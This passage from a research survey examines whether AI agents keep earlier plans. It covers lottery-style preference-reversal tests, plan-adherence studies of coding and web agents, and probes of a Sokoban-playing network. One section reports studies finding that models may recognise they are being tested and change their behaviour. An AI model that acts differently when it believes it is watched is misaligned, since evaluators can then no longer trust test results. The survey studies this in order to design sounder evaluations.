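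Another agent may have different weights, so the tester should use one-shot choices to find the range of prizes for which the test works. A control task checks whether the agent accepts offers regardless of their value. It replaces the later choice with the gamble alone, so that entering already gives the agent a 20% chance of 4,000. Swapping this for a 20% chance of 3,600 only lowers the prize, so an agent that still accepts is not doing so for the sake of commitment.

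### Patterns and their rival explanations

| Pattern of results | Type it suggests | Rival explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles on its own path, takes the 3,000 after a fresh start, refuses to swap for 3,600 | Resolute | Copying earlier text: it continues whatever plan is in the context | Supply a history with a plainly bad plan |
| Takes the 3,000 in every condition, refuses to swap for 3,600 | Naive | Lost context: the plan was no longer in the input | Inspect the exact input at the later choice |
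| Takes the 3,000 in every condition, swaps for 3,600 but not for 1,000 | Sophisticated | Habit from training: it tends to accept offers that seem generous | Offer the swap in the control task |
| Swaps even for 1,000 | Myopic | It did not understand what follows the draw | Question a copy about the rules |
| Gambles in every condition | Resolute, with the plan stored in the weights | Habit from training: it favours gambles of this kind, whatever it planned | Change the prizes so that the best early plan is to take the sure sum |
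| Gambles on its own path, chooses erratically after a fresh start | None | Unfamiliar starting state: it has never begun an episode there | Let it practise starting there on unrelated choices |

Kumaran and colleagues used a version of the check for copying. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task it could do almost perfectly. The model changed its answer 74.5% of the time when they had replaced it with the wrong one, but only 8.8% of the time when they had left it alone, so it was not simply copying.

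An agent can favour an action out of habit before it considers the situation. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents moved in one of four directions. Before any reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of 0.34 to the move it eventually made, compared with 0.25 by chance. When that move was to the right, the figure was 0.66. Swapping the labels and positions of the two options would reveal such a leaning.

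Entering the draw costs nothing, so a dislike of wasting money cannot explain why an agent sticks to the gamble. According to *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), people also stay with failing projects because they feel personally accountable for the decision to start. A language model may have learned to imitate this, in which case it should keep to a plan less often when told that somebody else made the plan.

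### Scoring actions instead of explanations

The test uses choices because a model's explanation can contradict its answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-4B chose between \$14 today and \$280 in 19 days. The model wrote that it would prefer the \$14 today, gave a reason, and then answered "later".

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, developed a way to score actions alone. The model reads about an event, along with fields that contain such things as reasons, memories and prohibitions. It then has to give one of six responses: option A, option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or invalid. The tester edits a field and decides before the model answers which response the edit should produce. The prompt does not show this hidden target. The score is

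$$B = P(\text{new target} \mid \text{relevant edit}) - P(\text{departure from old target} \mid \text{irrelevant edit}).$$

A model that follows 90% of the relevant edits but departs from the old target after 15% of the irrelevant ones scores $0.90 - 0.15 = 0.75$. Choosing among the six responses at random scores $1/6 - 5/6 \approx -0.67$, so a model cannot score well by behaving erratically.

Jia collected 57,816 scored responses from seven datasets. In all seven, an agent with the full set of fields scored higher than a more random agent without them. Jia acknowledges that this comparison is weak, because the random agent lacked information it needed. Jia also ran more demanding controls. Removing the decisive information from Qwen2.5-32B's input reduced its accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. Less complete removals, tried on four models, lowered accuracy by only about 4 points on average. In the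 condition with memory erased, deleting one statement of a plan may therefore do little if other text still implies it.

Jia also replaced the decisive field in the models' memory with one from a different event. GPT-5.4 mini followed the wrong field in 95.8% of cases and Qwen3-Max in 53.3%. Because the decisive field named the required response, following it was close to obeying an instruction. A tester who saw only that the models acted on their memory could mistake this for keeping a plan.

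The probes did not involve preference reversals, but a tester could adapt the score to the lottery. A relevant edit would change the recorded plan from gambling to taking the 3,000, and an irrelevant one would change the date. A high score would show that the agent's choices follow the recorded plan. The tester would need the other conditions to tell whether the agent is resolute or copies any plan it reads.

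### Copies, resets and editable memory

To learn what a person would have done without her history, experimenters have to ask other people, which yields only group averages, or ask her again later, when she may answer differently by chance or remember her first answer. With a learned agent, a tester can save its state at the later choice and run it on the same input hundreds of times, with no information passing between runs.

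A tester who can copy the agent also doesn't need deception such as Hey and Lotito's fixed chance moves. In the lottery task, three runs in four end at the draw, and the tester can discard them and start more runs.

An agent can give different answers when exactly the same test is repeated. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* points out that experiments on language models, unlike those on people, require choosing a temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same output each time, which hides the variation it would show in normal use. The tester should therefore use the temperature at which the agent normally runs.

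Cutting or splicing an agent's memory can also introduce gaps, contradictions or a change of writing style that the agent would never meet in practice. To measure the effect of the editing itself, the tester can delete and restore an irrelevant passage of the same length.

### Recognising the experiment

A model does not get tired or bored over a long series of questions, but its training data may describe the experiment. The lottery with 3,000 and 4,000 comes from a famous problem that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. A model that takes the sure sum may be repeating the usual human answer, so a test should use new numbers and a new story. For this reason, Ge and colleagues made their gambles similar but not identical to the classic ones.

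*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares textbook versions of five psychological experiments with versions that have the same structure but invented content. The findings on whether models reproduce the human effects were different for each experiment. A tester therefore cannot assume that recognising a task always shifts results in the same direction, and has to compare familiar and invented versions of the task being used.

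A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the task. Researchers usually keep human participants from knowing the exact purpose of an experiment, but leading models can often infer the intended task and may change their behaviour, according to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025). *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how a model may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

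It is less clear how often recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that detecting a test, acting on that knowledge and controlling the response were only weakly related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. However, a model could recognise a test without saying so.

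An agent's recognition that it is being tested matters most if it differs between the four conditions. A complete run may look like ordinary work, while a session that opens with a choice between 3,000 points and a gamble looks like a test. The resulting difference in behaviour would look like an effect of history. To check for this, the tester can ask an extra copy of the agent in each condition whether the situation looks like a test, so that the copies making the actual choices never see the question.

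### Rewards without payment

Economists pay participants to give them a reason to choose carefully. Points serve this purpose for a reinforcement-learning agent only if they correspond to the rewards it received in training. The developer can look up those rewards, but the agent may have learned to pursue something that was merely correlated with them.

For a language model, the reward is usually stated in the prompt. *EconEvals* tells the model to "choose one option for the user", so its answers may reflect what it thinks a user would want. Other prompts assign preferences directly. Abels and colleagues gave their models 24 descriptions of what to value, and the models' choices broadly matched them, though this varied between models and games.

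A tester could use such a prompt to create a reversal in a model that lacks one, for example by giving it the formula for probability weights. The test would then show how the model carries out assigned preferences, which may differ from how it acts on preferences it acquired in training. The wording also matters, because telling the model to weight probabilities "as seen from now" amounts to instructing it to re-optimise, while "as seen from the start of the game" amounts to instructing it to use resolute choice.

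### Plans that nobody has to state

Asking a person about her plan may change what she does later. With a learned agent, the tester can question a copy and let the original continue undisturbed. The tester can also have the copy make a binding choice before the draw, which shows which plan it prefers without asking it to describe one. For a small reinforcement-learning network, the tester can feed in every later situation and read off the probability of each action.

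The copy's answer may differ from the original's plan. If the agent decides at random, the copy may choose differently, and if the original had no plan, the question may cause the copy to make one. Ge and colleagues found that asking for an explanation also changed the choices of many models, particularly conversational ones. The tester should therefore question several copies and keep their answers separate from the runs used to calculate choice rates.

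### Runs, models and systems

Running one model fifty times measures a single subject repeatedly, whereas testing fifty students measures fifty subjects. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran a version of the marshmallow task 19,200 times, always with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each step, the odds that an agent claimed its marshmallow were 0.78 times as high if it could not see others as if it could (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.83). In another version, which the same researchers ran with eight models, being able to see others made no detectable difference. The narrow interval from the first version applied only to the one model tested.

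Testing more models helps, but their results may not be independent. Ge and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 within each of the two groups of leading models they tested, perhaps because developers use similar data and methods. For reinforcement-learning agents, the tester can train several networks from different random starting weights, as Thornley and colleagues did, and treat each network as a subject.

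It is also unclear what counts as the subject of the test. A person's brain, memories and habits are tested together, but the same model weights can run with different prompts, tools and memory software. Suppose the agent in the worked example runs on software that deletes old messages before the later choice. Its rate of gambling might fall from 70% to 30%, and the tester might call it naive instead of resolute, though the weights have not changed.

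Menon and colleagues found such a difference when they had models pursue profit for 15 steps and then told them to minimise emissions instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to take up the new goal in its standard mode but usually succeeded when it could reason at length first. Calling the model persistent would therefore be accurate only for its standard mode.

A type can also belong to a single run. If 28 histories always lead to the gamble and 12 never do, each run behaves consistently, but the weights have no single type. A tester who reports a type should therefore state the model version, instructions, temperature, tools and memory software used, and rerun the four conditions after changing each of these separately.

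## Whether language-model agents act on written plans

Most research on plans in language-model agents measures plan adherence, which is how closely an agent's actions match a plan it wrote or received, and does not try to sort the agents into types. But actions can match a written plan that the agent isn't using, and a plan that does guide the agent may stop doing so once its text has left the context.

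Researchers need to ask separately whether an agent's actions match its plan, whether changing the plan changes the actions, and whether the plan still affects them after its text is removed.

### Matching a supplied plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of matching. It covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and test code. In each run, the agent had to fix a real bug using GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a plan with four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests.

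The researchers compared this plan with no plan and with six variations. One variation left out reproduction and another left out validation. Two added a phase, either running the project's existing tests or summarising the changes. Another put the patch before reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

A program labels each action with a phase. For example, writing a new test counts as reproduction before the agent has edited the code and as validation afterwards. The program then calculates three numbers between 0 and 1:

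- Coverage, $c$, is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order, $o$, is the largest number of planned phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity, $f$, is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together.

The overall score is $(c \times o \times f)^{1/3}$. A run that navigates, patches and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so it scores 0.63.

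With the standard plan, Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order but also did things outside the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction, especially on easy bugs. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often left out phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

An agent can get a high score without using the plan. Even with no plan in the prompt, most Devstral-small runs went through the same four phases in order. If such a run also uses the project's existing tests, it scores $(1 \times 1 \times 4/5)^{1/3} \approx 0.93$ against a plan the agent never saw. Devstral-small averaged 0.92 on the bugs it fixed when it had the plan in its prompt and a reminder every five steps. Liu and colleagues think the models learned this workflow in training.

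The reordered plan is a better test because it conflicts with that habit. Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug before patching it. On the bugs it fixed, its order score was 0.75, the score for a run that goes through all four phases in the old order. Its overall score was 0.84, so an agent can ignore the only change in its instructions and still appear to comply well.

The measure may even give disobedient runs higher scores here. If the researchers kept the same labels for this plan, a test written after the patch would count as validation, so an obedient run would appear to lack a reproduction phase. The obedient run would score 0.83, while a run in the old order with no extra phases would score 0.91.

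The plan did have some influence. When it left out only the reproduction step, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan. Each model fixed fewer bugs when the whole plan was removed. The drop was particularly large for DeepSeek-R1, although it had followed the plan least.

Success rates are a poor guide to why DeepSeek-R1 did worse, because changing the plan also disrupted its use of tools. It produced badly formatted tool calls in 349 cases when the plan left out reproduction and 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end.

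### Plans that agents write themselves

SWE-agent's developers wrote the standard plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write their own plans. The tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified). In the condition most relevant here, the model wrote a plan and then chose one action at a time, with the plan in its context but nothing forcing the model to follow it.

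A program checked whether the agent carried out every scorable step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

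Longer plans passed less often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's pass rate fell from 36.7% for plans of four or five steps to 21.4% for plans of six or seven. Gemma's fell from 49.6% to 4.8%.

Some of this decline comes from the rule that a single missed step fails the whole plan. If DeepSeek carried out each step with the same probability regardless of plan length, its pass rate for the longer plans would be about 24%, close to the actual figure. The same calculation for Gemma gives about 36%, well above its actual rate, so Gemma became much worse at following each step in longer plans. Longer plans may also belong to harder tasks.

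It is also hard to judge whether a run followed its plan. Two people checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement with them was similar (0.31 and 0.34). The percentages in the table are therefore rough.

### Scoring an agent that changes its plan

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures plan adherence by having a language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent's actions match each planned or replanned step. An agent that changes its plan can therefore still get full marks if it follows the new one. A separate score for plan quality covers whether the new plan deals with whatever prompted the change.

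If a test gives full marks to any agent that replaces its plan and follows the new one, a naive agent would get full marks, because it writes a new plan before every action and takes only the first step. Full marks still seem reasonable for an agent that plans to buy a part from one supplier, finds it out of stock, then writes a new plan to buy it from another supplier and does so.

Oota and colleagues tested a design in which the agent writes a plan, carries out one step, checks the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary. On ALFWorld, agents with this design completed 100% of their planned steps with all three models, while agents that kept a fixed plan completed between 86% and 93%.

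The judges used by Jia and colleagues gave fairly consistent scores when they reread the same record, with an average agreement of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. But this consistency doesn't show which plan the actions should be scored against. To test whether agents keep their plans, a scorer should save the first plan and report separately how well the actions match it and the latest plan.

### Switching a plan and removing it

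To find out whether a plan affects an agent's actions, researchers have to change the plan and keep everything else the same. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) did this in *The Default Trap*, at points where an agent could usefully look up either of two things first, A or B. The order did not affect the underlying records. In one task, the A plan began "The investigation of ratings for the listed Paris hotels comes first." The B plan was identical except that it had "prices" instead of "ratings". In a third condition, the agent received no plan.

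The main experiment used 160 tasks from simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and from a collection of travel, messaging, office and banking tasks. For each task, the researchers prepared two pairs of plans with different wording. For each pair, they ran each plan twice and the condition without a plan once. They did this with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, for a total of 3,200 runs. Each run stopped when the agent looked up A or B, or when something else, such as an error, ended it.

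Let $p_A$ be the probability that the agent looks up A first, with the condition in brackets. The effect of switching plans is

$$D_A = p_A(\text{A plan}) - p_A(\text{B plan}),$$

and the effect of having the A plan instead of no plan is

$$R_A = p_A(\text{A plan}) - p_A(\text{no plan}).$$

The difference between having no plan and having the B plan is

$$G_A = p_A(\text{no plan}) - p_A(\text{B plan}).$$

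It follows that $D_A = R_A + G_A$, because the probability without a plan cancels out. A plan can therefore seem to have almost no effect when researchers remove it, yet have a large effect when they switch it for another.

In the shop tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose A in 90.89% of runs with the A plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B plan. In percentage points, that gives

$$90.63 = 5.99 + 84.64.$$

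The model chose A in 84.90% of runs without a plan, so an A plan could add at most 15.10 points, and it added 6. The B plan had far more room to make a difference, and raised the share of runs that chose B from 2.60% to 94.01%. A researcher who only removed the A plan would see just the 6-point difference and might wrongly conclude that the model takes little notice of plans. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap.

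Chance variation between runs was much smaller than the effect of switching the plan. When the researchers repeated the same input, Luna's runs in the shop tasks ended differently about 5% of the time. Across the three groups of tasks and two models, switching the plan changed how often the agents chose A by 67 to 99 points, while removing the A plan changed it by 6 to 24 points.

These averages include tasks in which the plan had no visible effect. In the Paris hotel task, Luna looked up prices in all five runs that used the wording quoted above, including the two with instructions to start with ratings.

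### How the order of a list changes the result

Without a plan, an agent's choice can depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. In a second experiment, A was the first record in a customer's list of orders or reservations and B was the last. Li and colleagues reversed the list in half of the 2,160 runs and added a third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows Luna's results in the shop tasks.

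| Measure | Original list | Reversed list |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that chose A without a plan | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Effect of the A plan on choosing A, compared with no plan | 3.3 points | 100.0 points |
| Effect of the B plan on choosing B, compared with no plan | 100.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Effect on choosing A of switching between the plans | 100.0 points | 100.0 points |

With no plan, the model tended to open whichever record came first. Reversing the list therefore made the A plan appear to have a very large effect compared with no plan, where before it had appeared to have almost none, although the plan and the records were the same. In every combination of task and model, reversing the list reduced how often the model chose A without a plan by 63 to 98 points. The effect of switching plans stayed between 97 and 100 points.

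The same problem can affect any test that deletes a plan to see what the agent does next, including the erased-memory condition in the four-way comparison described earlier. If the agent's default behaviour matches the plan, deleting the plan will change little. Replacing the plan with its opposite avoids this.

### A plan or just an instruction?

The models may have been following an instruction about what to do first and largely ignoring the rest of the plan. In a further 3,240 runs, Li and colleagues gave some agents the full plan and others only the sentence that set the priority. In the shop and airline tasks, switching that sentence changed how often agents chose A by 87 to 100 points. The full plan sometimes had a smaller effect than the sentence alone. For GPT-5.4 mini in the shop tasks, its effect on the choice of B was 10 points smaller.

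The text surrounding the priority also affected choices. When the researchers kept the general guidance but replaced the priority with a neutral reminder, GPT-5.4 mini chose A in the airline tasks 26.7 points more often than with no plan. Removing a plan therefore removes the influence of this text as well as the plan's priorities.

Following the plan did not clearly help the agents finish their work. All three models attempted 40 tasks three times under each condition, for a total of 1,080 runs. In the shop tasks, switching plans changed Luna's first choice by 93.3 points, but its success rate was 80.0% with no plan, 77.8% with the A plan and 75.6% with the B plan.

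The plans changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points compared with no plan. For the shop and airline tasks, every confidence interval included or touched zero, so these plans may have helped or harmed somewhat. The largest fall, from 100% to 80.6%, was Gemini's in the mixed collection, which had only 12 tasks. In the airline tasks, Gemini processed about 50% more text with either plan than with none, with little or no gain in success.

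### After the plan has left the context

Li and colleagues kept the plan visible throughout each run, so their results do not show whether a plan still has an effect once the agent can no longer see it. At that point, the plan can affect later choices only through traces such as saved notes or reasoning that repeats part of it.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied how much an earlier plan changes a model's internal state at later steps. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks. They asked the model, before its second action, to list every action it planned to take, and kept the request and reply in its context.

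They then made a second version of each run that kept the actions, observations and written thoughts but removed the request and the plan. At each step they fed both versions to the model and compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes on the way to its next output. They measured the contrast between the two lists as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

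Mehta and Datta call this method replay pairing. Its main advantage is that different actions cannot make the two versions diverge, because the model's output in the version without the plan never affects what happens next.

The average contrast fell from 0.453 just before the first action after the plan to 0.110 just before the second. It fell similarly, from 0.382 to 0.068, in a smaller model from the same family tested on 20 tasks. Before the plan, when the two histories were still identical, the contrast was practically zero.

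A simple statistical model that predicted the later contrast from the hidden state explained 85% of the variation on tasks it had not seen. The number of steps since the plan explained 58%, which shows that the contrast depends on more than the number of steps. However, the researchers chose which layer of the network to use after looking at all the data.

The falling contrast does not show that the model forgot its plan. In one version the plan was always present, and in the other it never had been. Mehta and Datta list several reasons why the contrast could change that have little to do with the plan's content:

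- One history is longer, so the same later words occupy different positions in the two versions.
- One history contains an extra exchange, which changes the shape of the conversation. Comparing the plan with unrelated text of the same length would help to measure this.
- Both versions contain the agent's later thoughts, which may restate the plan. If they do, the contrast can shrink because the plan's content has found its way into both versions.

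The last problem is worse for models that write long reasoning before each action. Deleting that reasoning from only one version does not solve it, because when the researchers tried this, the two versions already differed before the plan appeared. Qwen3-32B, which writes such reasoning, was an exception to the pattern, and its contrast grew over 15 tasks to about 0.13.

The researchers also looked at 31 runs in which another language model judged that the agent had strayed from its plan. On average, the contrast fell below 0.05 about four and a half steps before the first judged departure. Since the contrast usually falls soon after the plan anyway, this order is weak evidence that the fall led to the departure.

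In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta did delete old messages while the agent was working. Each condition had 150 runs on 30 tasks.

| What stayed in the agent's context | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the four latest messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

The agents succeeded much less often when old messages were deleted, even if the plan was kept. They had also lost the record of where they had been and what they had found, and a plan to "pick up the mug and heat it" does not help an agent that has no record of where the mug is. The three lower figures differ by at most six runs. The researchers kept only the totals, so nobody can work out how much of the difference comes from variation between tasks.

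Reminders worked better in the study by Liu and colleagues, where repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Those agents kept their history, and the reminder contained a standard method for fixing bugs rather than a list of particular objects and places. A reminder may be more useful when it redirects an agent that has strayed from its plan than when it replaces missing information.

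Neither of Mehta and Datta's experiments isolates retention. They point out that a proper test would let both copies of an agent read the plan and work with it for a while before deleting it from one copy.

### Moving the commitment into software

Software around a language model can also store a plan, so the agent doesn't depend on the model to keep track of it. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built such a system to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The language model proposes goals and experiments. Ordinary code accepts or rejects these proposals, turns the accepted ones into a plan and stores it for the part of the system that acts.

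The score for abandoning the plan was 0 with the store of commitments switched on and 1, the highest possible, with it switched off. But the comparison comes from one game, with three runs in each condition. One run without the store never produced a plan to score, so the score of 1 comes from only two runs. The hundreds of steps in each run do not make up for the small number of games and runs.

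A high score would also be unsurprising even if the agent were behaving sensibly, because with the store switched off, the agent has no plan to abandon. The software works out which plan the complete system would have made and counts how often the agent departs from it, but the agent never sees that plan.

The experiment therefore shows that this agent did not reproduce the plan by itself, and that code can make a system keep to a plan. None of the 52 runs in the project completed a level, so the experiment does not show that keeping to the plan was useful.

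### When leaving a plan is the better course

Plans for using websites often fail because a page doesn't look as the agent expected. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, using 104 tasks on live websites. Their agent divides a task into subgoals and attempts them in order. If it repeatedly fails at one, it decides whether it can still use the plan. If so, it continues from the last subgoal it completed. Otherwise it writes a new plan from its current position.

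The paper reports that one round of replanning substantially improved both subgoal completion and whole-task success. Some of this gain may come from the extra attempt, or from what the agent learned during the first one. But if the agent was trying to click a missing button, repeating that step would not have helped.

Aghzal and colleagues had a language model compare each plan with a list of steps based on experts' annotations. After replanning, the share of expert steps with an exact counterpart in the plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language. One possible reason is that a plan written halfway through a task can leave out steps the agent has already completed. Similarity to a good opening plan is therefore a poor measure of a revised plan's quality.

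Replanning does not always help. Oota and colleagues tested designs that allow a rough comparison between revising a plan after each step and keeping it fixed. On ALFWorld, revising did better with all three models, for example by 63% to 56% with DeepSeek. On SWE-bench Verified, the fixed plan did better with two of the three, for example by 30% to 24% with Qwen. Revising did better in seven of all twelve combinations of tasks and models.

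ALFWorld agents often have to search for objects, so a plan made at the start may well be wrong. That could explain why revising helped there, but the two designs also used different prompts.

A plan can also do harm when the agent carries out one of its steps badly. Liu and colleagues found a few bugs that agents reliably fixed without a plan but not with the standard one: 16 for Devstral-small, 7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 for each of the other two models. In the runs they inspected, the agent followed the plan and wrote a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong. The agent then kept changing its patch and failing the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because it had seen the solution in training. These cases therefore do not show that skipping tests is a good habit.

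### Obeying a plan and keeping one's own

None of these experiments created a preference reversal. The order in which the agents in *The Default Trap* looked up A and B did not affect the records. The programming agents' goal was a working patch throughout. Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents could all have behaved the same way in these tasks, so an agent's type cannot be inferred from how closely it adhered to its plan.

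A visible plan from the developer is also a standing instruction. An agent that re-optimises before every action and aims to do what the developer asks would look up A when it read the A plan and B when it read the B plan. It would therefore show the large switching effects that Li and colleagues found while giving no weight to its own earlier decisions.

A resolute agent might also follow the supplied plan, but the experiment could not show that it was resolute, because the agent received the plan before making the choice and had not committed itself to a different one.

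Oota and colleagues studied agents that wrote their own plans, and in most groups of tasks the agents usually failed to carry them out in full. This is weak evidence that they re-optimise, because a resolute agent can also fail to complete its plan. It may run out of steps, make a mistake, or have to fill a gap in the plan, for example when a mug is not in the expected cupboard.

The evidence that agents act on a priority they can see is much stronger than the evidence that they complete a long plan of their own. But the two findings come from different tests, since choosing what to look up first is a single decision, while completing a plan requires every step to go right.

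For a language model, there may be little difference between its own plan and a supplied one, because both reach it as text. The lottery test described earlier already includes replacing the agent's record with one that contains the opposite plan. The tester could also label each version as the agent's own or somebody else's, to find out whether it matters whose plan it is. The agent might follow whichever plan it could read, whatever the label. If it instead kept a plan labelled as its own after the reversal, but not the same plan labelled as somebody else's, that would be much better evidence of resolute choice.

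## Evidence from inside the network

An agent that stores a plan can take the same actions as one that works out the same plan again at every step. Researchers can edit a written plan to test whether a language model depends on it, but a game-playing network produces no written plan, and a language model may choose a plan without writing it down. Researchers can learn more by examining the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output.

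A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from those numbers. In each of 1,000 episodes, a researcher could record the gym agent's network memory just after the agent buys the membership, and note whether it then exercises. The researcher fits the probe to half of the records and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts the later choice well, the memory contains information about that choice. Researchers keep probes simple so that they cannot do much calculation of their own.

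A probe can make good predictions from information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing numbers inside the network while it runs and checking whether its actions change. In the gym example, they could shift the memory in the direction that the probe associates with going home and see whether the agent goes home.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

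The most detailed work of this kind uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. The network solves 97.3% of levels it has not seen.

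The network's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers three times before each move, in rounds called ticks, and starts the next move with the numbers left after the last tick. The researchers trained it with exponential discounting, which produces no preference reversals. The experiments can therefore show only whether the network contains a plan and what happens to that plan, not whether the network is resolute, naive or sophisticated.

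For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, yet it did far better than a comparison probe that used the board itself. This suggests that the network had already computed these facts.

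When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually link boxes to targets and trace a route for the agent. Other probes, which predicted the agent's move one to ten steps ahead, did only a little better than comparison probes, even though they had 64 times as many parameters as the probes for single squares. The network therefore seems to represent its plan as a map of what will happen on each square rather than as an ordered list of moves.

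### How the plan develops

The first version of the map is often wrong. In one level, the arrows initially showed a box being pushed down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and target. Within a few ticks, they showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. To measure such improvements, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps (15 ticks) of 1,000 levels. During that time, the arrows became better predictions of what the agent later did.

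Extra time helped most when the agent had to look far ahead. The researchers built levels in which one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but to reach that rate it needed two extra steps at length 10 and three at length 14. In the longest corridors, the arrows grew backwards from the far end, and the planned first move changed when the arrows reached the entrance.

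This shows that the network carries unfinished planning from one step to the next. The board did not change while the agent stood still, so a network that restarted its planning at each step would have had the same plan after five steps as after one.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a similar network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time without anyone holding it still, and that training encourages this. They also found that the network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. This doesn't show that the network stores a finished plan, because nothing in Sokoban happens by chance and a network that rebuilt the same plan before every move would be just as predictable.

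### Altering the plan

To find out whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues used levels where the agent normally takes a short route over a long one. They edited the network's memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of about the same size.

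| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route: probe's pattern | Random pattern | Agent pushes the box along the long route: probe's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network. But the probe's patterns did much better in every layer. Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels that the agent could not solve without extra time, adding a single arrow in the right place let it solve some.

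The internal plan therefore influences what the agent does. But the experiment does not show that the plan lasts, because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step. If the network had rebuilt its old plan before each move, the edit would have overwritten that plan each time.

### Carried forward or rebuilt at each move

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether the network keeps its plan. They studied a network of the same design and could read its plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square generally means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction.

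Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, so that they held only what the network had just computed, cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. The network therefore depends on plan information from earlier steps. But it also needs several steps to build a plan, and constant erasing would interrupt that process, so the drop could come from losing a finished plan or from never having had time to make one.

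Squares that two boxes cross in different directions provide better evidence of storage. The network has separate channels for the near and the distant future. The distant-future channel represents the second box's direction well before the first box has moved, and this information moves to the near-future channel once the first box has gone. The researchers traced this transfer mainly to one of the four gates that update each layer's memory. The network seems to keep a later part of its plan until it is needed, although it might also refresh that part at every step.

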